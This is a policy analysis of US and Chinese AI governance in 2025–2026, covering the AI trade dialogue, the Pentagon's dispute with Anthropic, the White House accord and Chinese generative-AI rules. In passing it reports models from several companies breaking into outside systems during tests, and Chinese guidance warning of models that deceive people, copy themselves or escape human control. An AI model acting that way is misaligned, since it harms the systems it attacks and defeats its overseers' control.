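Political scientist Daniel Drezner considers this style of bargaining typical of Trump. *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage* (Drezner, 2026) describes how Trump, after meeting Xi in May 2026, called a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip." Trump mostly wanted China to buy American goods. Drezner thinks linking issues this way can make sense for a country with leverage in many areas, but he objects to doing it without limit. Most earlier administrations negotiated issues separately, which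 he thinks is right where existing institutions and norms work.

One drawback is that other governments stop relying on a policy once it can be traded for concessions. Taiwan had been waiting months for weapons that Washington had urged it to buy. Calcara and Meyers report that European leaders worry any part of American chip policy could change in the next deal with China. The same doubt would weaken a future agreement to limit the training of frontier models. Chip controls are one of the few ways to enforce such a limit, and a country would have little reason to accept it if its rivals could get an exemption in a deal over soybeans or rare earths.

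### The AI dialogue with China

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, separately from trade. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed after Trump took office. Asia Society blames the lapse mainly on staffing, because the diplomats and White House generalists who ran the talks had no technical expertise or authority over frontier models.

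The new US-China AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations led by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced another round for November and a channel for handling AI incidents.

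China and the US announced the AI safety channel alongside several trade measures. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) lists a two-month extension of the trade truce, a pledge to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and Chinese purchases of at least 10 million metric tons of American coal. The two governments discussed AI and trade in the same set of meetings, but neither said publicly that the AI talks depended on the trade measures, and there is no visible bargain linking them.

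Events in November also suggest that China's cooperation on AI depends only loosely on its access to chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal around the time of the leaders' summit in Shenzhen. Yet AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If China had made cooperation on AI depend on access to chips, it would have had a good reason to refuse. But the promise may have demanded too little of China to be worth withholding, since outsiders can hardly check how an army makes its decisions.

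Holding the AI talks alongside trade talks has practical advantages. Unlike the Geneva diplomats, Bessent has the president's confidence and meets his Chinese counterpart regularly. A breakdown over tariffs could end the AI talks too, but Geneva's failure shows that a separate channel isn't safe either.

The agenda may again favour conventional security threats. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Asia Society expects cooperation to begin with preventing the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to extend to loss of control only if the talks go very well. It considers biological and nuclear risks easier to discuss than cyberattacks, because neither government wants others to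 acquire biological or nuclear weapons, while each suspects the other of hacking. Cyberattacks, which dominate American testing, could therefore be one of the hardest subjects to discuss with China.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The safety measures that security officials have kept so far concern what criminals, terrorists or foreign governments might do with AI. Anthropic tried to limit what the American government could do with it, seeking assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Officials can use such a designation to shut a supplier out of defence work, under laws that Congress wrote with sabotage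 and spying by adversaries in mind.

The government argues that it needs control over the AI its military uses. A commander needs to know that a system will work in a crisis, and a company that can retrain or restrict its model might change it at the wrong moment. Voters can remove a president but not a company's executives, so on this view elected officials should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. If every supplier added its own conditions, the military might have to check a dozen contracts before using its software.

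Anthropic's side can answer that a supplier knows better than its customer what a product can safely do. Current models make mistakes that could kill people if no human checked their choice of target, and much surveillance law predates software that can assemble scattered records into a profile of almost anyone. The Pentagon could also have declined the contract on these terms and bought another company's model, which would have been ordinary business, but labeling the supplier a security risk may drive away other customers.

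In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

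The majority's reasoning could apply to any company that updates its own models, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms, so it is a weak explanation for singling out Anthropic. A company that has already asked for limits might, however, seem more likely to enforce them. Other developers now have to consider that they could lose more than one contract by asking for a similar clause.

The administration may object less to the limits than to a company setting them. Its agreement with Xi on human involvement in military decisions resembles part of what Anthropic wanted. But the agreement leaves the military to judge its own conduct, while a contract would have given an outsider grounds to complain.

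The quarrel also damaged security work that both sides support. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026 because he had worked at Anthropic. People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, so ruling out candidates over a past employer leaves the government with fewer qualified testers.

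### The September 2026 accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against his company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to AI. Leaders of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

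1. Controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator does its own assessment.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The first layer closely resembles CAISI's list of subjects, with alignment added. Alignment was probably added largely because of the summer's incidents, in which models from several companies broke into outside systems during tests. Security officials had found the risk of a model ignoring its developer's intentions fairly abstract, but hacking a company is a cyber incident. A new safety concern can evidently join the security agenda once it looks like a familiar threat, a route that is not open to discrimination.

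Biden's order had required companies to send their test results to the government, whereas under the accord the reports go to a company's own directors. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people might oversee it.

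Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks, the White House adviser, treated the companies' acceptance of responsibility as a success in itself. Independent auditors could still find problems that a company had missed or preferred to ignore. The accord would do more for safety if the auditors could also tell the public or a regulator what they found.

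Trump argued against stronger rules the same day. He described AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place", and said he would never stifle the technology. Asked about working with China, he said he had not wanted to do anything "because we're leading". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that two weeks earlier he had rejected a coordinated slowdown that the heads of leading AI companies supported.

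This version of the competition argument leaves little room for precautions that slow development, because it holds that a country can't risk slowing down when it is behind and has no reason to make a deal when it is ahead. It still allows measures that delay nobody, such as an incident channel or an audit that a company arranges for itself. A government worried about China could instead conclude that a stolen or uncontrollable model would help China, and require developers to prevent theft and keep their models under control.

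Security may not be the main reason for the accord. It came five weeks before the midterm elections, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Voters' worries may have led to the promises, while the race with China gave a reason to keep them voluntary.

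The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. Until Congress does so, a company that skips its audit breaks no rule.

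## How China combines AI development policy with AI controls

Chinese law requires a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if it offers the public a chatbot that could sway public opinion. The American companies that signed Trump's accord face no such legal requirement. The Chinese government also wants AI in nearly every industry by 2030.

The Communist Party's leaders set the goals for both developing and controlling AI, so supporters of a safety rule don't have to trade concessions for votes in the legislature. Most of the bargaining is among ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is responsible for what people see online, while the planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and the industry ministry want AI companies to grow. When several agencies issue a rule jointly, each can hold it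 up by refusing to sign, as a voting bloc can hold up a bill, but the leadership can order a ministry to give way.

### What changed between April and July 2023

The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Digital Policy Alert's *China* translates the final rules, which took effect in August.

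| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the public has no access | Narrowed |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Take effective measures to improve accuracy | Narrowed |
| Training data | Ensure that it is accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve these qualities | Narrowed |
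| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it promptly, retrain the model and report to the authorities | Deadline removed, reporting added |
| Security assessment | All public services | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Narrowed |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban | Removed |
| Overuse and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors | Narrowed |
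| Fines set by the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None | Removed |
| Political content | Reflect socialist values, no subversion or separatism | Same, and no damage to China's image or interests | Kept and widened |
| Foreign services | No specific clause | Regulator can have them blocked | Added |
| Support for the AI industry | One general article | New articles on applications, chips, computing power and data | Added |

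China's draft rules on generative AI already contained the words "to the public", though The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* treats them as an important addition. The final rules added an explicit exemption for organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This exemption matters for frontier safety because a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without having any duties under these rules.

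The regulator relaxed the accuracy requirement between the draft and the final rules. A provider whose chatbot invented a court case would have been in breach under the draft, but under the final rules it is in breach only if it has failed to take effective measures against such errors. Sun and Zeng point out in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the original duty on training data was practically impossible to meet, since developers rely heavily on text from the internet.

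The draft would have required a security assessment of every public service, so the final assessment requirement was also a reduction, although Sun and Zeng present it as offsetting the lighter penalties. The removal of the fine matters less than it may seem, because the maximum was only about $14,000 and regulators can still suspend a service or apply penalties from other laws.

By contrast, the regulator extended the political rules to people who use generative AI as well as companies that provide it, and added national security and China's image to the list of things that content must not harm. It also kept the general duty to prevent discrimination and extended it to cover health, but dropped a separate ban on discriminating by a user's race, nationality or sex.

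TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, shows what a security assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, of which eight concern socialist values and nine concern discrimination. In tests, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit prevents developers from passing with a chatbot that refuses too many questions to be useful, so the test supports AI development as well as control. The document also tells developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these risks.

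### Who softened the rules

The Cyberspace Administration wrote the draft alone and issued the final rules with six other agencies. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) lists the planning agency and the ministries of education, science and industry among the six. Sun and Zeng expect the planning, science and industry agencies, rather than the Cyberspace Administration, to oversee AI promotion. The other two agencies, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, had good reason to keep the political rules strict.

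This looks like a bargain in which the development agencies got lighter duties and new clauses promoting AI, while the other agencies kept control of content. But companies also lobbied, and Sun and Zeng trace several changes to comments from Baidu, SenseTime and other companies, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry.

Some of the changes needed no lobbying, since any competent drafter would have dropped a guarantee of true output once engineers explained that companies couldn't meet it. But companies could have obeyed the ban on profiling and paid a modest fine, so pressure from industry or the development agencies is a more plausible explanation for the changes to those provisions.

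The public comment period closed on 10 May, the Cyberspace Administration approved the text internally on 23 May, and the seven agencies issued it on 10 July. Nobody outside the government knows whether the other ministries changed anything in those last seven weeks or had already secured their changes by 23 May.

Enforcement began with approvals, and public penalties came later. By early September 2023, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and could offer generative AI to the public. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) describes action by Shanghai's internet regulator in 2025 as the first publicly disclosed penalties against domestic companies under such rules. The regulator had ordered three companies to take services offline, and they had resumed them without approval or adequate safeguards. The cases included pornographic images, a cloned voice and instructions for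 exposing people's private information, so officials use the rules against ordinary harms as well as political speech.

### The comprehensive law that has not arrived

Each year, China's cabinet, the State Council, publishes a list of the laws it intends to draft. Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023) reports that the 2023 list included a draft Artificial Intelligence Law. The draft was also on the 2024 list. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", according to a translation quoted in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

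The State Council dropped the draft AI law from its legislative plan in 2025. It promised only to advance legislation for the "sound development" of AI, and the legislature's plan used similar words.

The wording became stronger again in 2026. In its annual report in March, the legislature promised more research on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). In May the State Council said in its legislative work plan that it would accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development. But this promise appears only in the plan's preface, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. The AI law is not among the 14 bills due for submission that year or the 28 that ministries were preparing for later.

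The planning agency has since become the most visible advocate of an AI law. In July its spokesperson called for faster work on the law, in a briefing that also reported growth above 30% in AI industries and computing capacity at 2.8 times the previous year's level (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*). On 3 November another agency official promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law and to set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. China still had no dedicated national AI law (Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). The same day, agency officials said they would extend AI to more industries to create new sources of growth (China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026).

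Three days later, the legislature's Standing Committee ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica. It ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among the measures adopted.

Nobody outside the government knows what the official draft would have required, so the delay can't be counted as the loss of a safety rule. The 2023 rules and the filing system remained in force throughout, but they have low legal rank, and the agencies that issued them can rewrite them without a vote.

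Local legislatures are also writing their own AI laws. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the official news magazine Liaowang, describes these laws as a way to scout the path for national safety rules. A city can test a rule before the whole country adopts it, but cities also compete for AI companies, so they may be reluctant to test expensive rules.

### Which documents bind developers

China put AI into a national law in October 2025, when legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law. They added an article on AI between the first reading in September and the final vote, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The article gives the state the tasks of supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no test that a model must pass and no penalty for developers.

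| Document | What it contains on AI risk | New duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus plan, August 2025 | Opaque models, false output, discrimination, and systems for risk warning and emergency response | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Loss of human control, and help with nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons | None, advice only |
| Cybersecurity Law's AI article, January 2026 | Ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision | None directly |
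| Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 plan, October 2025 | Better AI laws and ethics, and stronger national security capacity in AI | None |

AI Plus, the State Council's plan for spreading AI through the economy, calls for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It sets no comparable target for safety, such as a share of models that must pass an outside test.

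The governance framework comes closest to the concerns of Western frontier-safety groups. Drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, it discusses the possibility of AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control. It also warns that extremists could learn about weapons from a model trained on very broad data. The framework is voluntary for developers, as Trump's accord is for American companies. It could still matter later, because Chinese committees often turn technical guidance into standards that regulators then use to assess companies.

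The amendments to the Cybersecurity Law give the state a general instruction on frontier risks, but they raise the maximum fine for internet companies that fail to remove prohibited information. When the consequences are especially serious, the fine can now reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), a hundred times the largest fine in the April 2023 draft.

In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, views the AI article more favourably, calling it a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. Ministries can cite the article when they write new rules, but they can cite it just as well to subsidise computing power, and it provides no guidance for when the rules and subsidies conflict.

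### Labels, companions and driverless cars

Binding rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, six days after the State Council published AI Plus. Providers must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn their users. A mandatory national standard specifies the format. The rules started fifteen months before the EU's deadline for marking the output of systems already on sale.

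The industry ministry was one of the four agencies that issued the labelling rules, so involving a development agency doesn't always weaken controls. Labelling burdens companies less than a delayed release would, and it helps the authorities trace both rumours and fraud. The rules also let a provider supply content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, as long as the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

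In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for AI companions. The draft covers services that imitate human traits and "engage in emotional interactions with the public", according to Chambers, a legal directory. Providers would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human would have to take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. Companies could not design a companion to make people dependent on it. The drafters also encouraged companion services in culture and elderly care, combining promotion with control as the 2023 rules did.

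In August 2026 the legislature considered a more demanding safety test as part of a bill that is mostly about ordinary traffic. The bill, a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, also covers drunk driving, electric bicycles and groups of people who exercise on roads. Zhang and Peng (2026), in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*, report that a self-driving car would have to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules before it could be registered and used on the road. Manufacturers or importers would be responsible for the car's traffic violations and could not exaggerate what it can do.

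The road bill was among the 14 that the State Council planned to submit in 2026, so an AI safety rule reached the legislature inside a general bill while the comprehensive AI law stayed off the list. One contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* explains that existing law was not designed for cars without drivers, so the industry can't proceed until the government acts. Carmakers therefore need a law and must accept a test to get one, whereas frontier developers need no such permission to train a larger model. This is substantive linkage, since the test makes it possible to open the roads to driverless cars.

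### Clean power without model safety

China concentrates much of its computing in national hubs, many of them in the west, where land and renewable power are plentiful. In July 2024 the planning agency and other departments set a target for new data centres in these hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025. In 2025 the energy authorities added the data centres to the industries with renewable-power quotas. The quota for new sites in the hubs was also 80%.

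That year, however, Chinese authorities only monitored whether data centres met their quotas. They assessed compliance only for aluminium smelters. Companies can also count green certificates toward the total, so a data centre can run on coal power at night and still meet its quota. Biden's 2025 land order would not have allowed this.

Unlike Biden's order, the Chinese electricity rules contain no model-safety condition, so a company doesn't lose its electricity if its model is unsafe. An operator that misses the renewable share also keeps its permission to run a model. Separate agencies handle electricity and model safety, so ministers can tighten the rules on either without reopening the other.

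Chinese officials have tied cheap electricity to industrial policy rather than AI safety. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut large data centres' power bills by up to half if they used Chinese chips. The same subsidy could in principle depend on safety tests, which companies would have a strong reason to accept, but local officials evidently cared more about replacing American chips.

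### How specialists read the record

Specialists disagree most about why the AI law was missing from the 2025 plan. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote in Legal Daily that the change did not make legislation less important or urgent. According to Zhang, the government wants a comprehensive law as well as laws on data, algorithms and particular uses, and the plan's broader wording gives it room to coordinate them. Zhang cites other measures that were adopted after dropping off legislative plans, such as a regulation protecting children online.

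The stronger language of 2026 supports Zhang's view that the deletion was strategic. But Zhang also helped lead the group that wrote *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang and Yang), an unofficial draft by legal scholars, and so has an interest in treating the project as still active. Zhang was also writing in an official newspaper, where it may be easier to call a deletion strategic than to call it a retreat.

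Chambers describes an actual change of direction, from a standalone law to rules within the existing legal system. Geopolitechs agrees with Zhang that China isn't abandoning regulation, but interprets the new wording as a sign of a strong focus on development and considers a law like the EU's unlikely. It adds that some American companies argue against strict US rules by pointing out that China has no comprehensive AI law. They seldom mention that a Chinese competitor must pass a security assessment before launching a public chatbot.

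Zhi argues for specific rules first and a comprehensive law later, when officials better understand the technology and its uses. The version published by China Daily, *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), treats removing barriers to AI development as the present priority. It also recommends eventually moving algorithm filing and security assessments into higher-level law, which would make them harder for ministries to drop. A future AI law could both remove barriers and entrench these requirements, so its title will be little guide to whether growth or safety took priority.

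DigiChina's contributor writes that the Chinese state tolerates a new industry and often delays sweeping intervention "until problems become highly visible". That fits the companion rules fairly well, but not the 2023 rules, which officials drafted before any Chinese chatbot had many users. Regulators may act early when a technology could spread political content they can't control, and wait for visible harm in most other areas. If so, frontier AI risks would probably have to look like a threat to state security before regulators made safety tests binding. The governance framework's mention of weapons may be a first step toward treating them that way.

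All these readings rest on very little evidence about the bargaining. In the EU, the Commission, Parliament and the Council each publish an opening position, even if their final talks are poorly recorded. For China's 2023 rules, the record consists of one draft and one final text. Companies' comments on the draft are not public, so Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, had to infer their likely content from public statements by companies and lawyers.

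Even less is known about the AI law. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) notes that the official draft was not available, and foreign analysts have mostly studied scholars' proposals instead. One proposal would require a licence for AI activities on a "negative list" and only registration for the rest, but the government may not have adopted or even considered that idea. Without the official text, outsiders cannot tell whether the draft ever required frontier models to be tested, and so whether the development agencies had any such requirement to remove.
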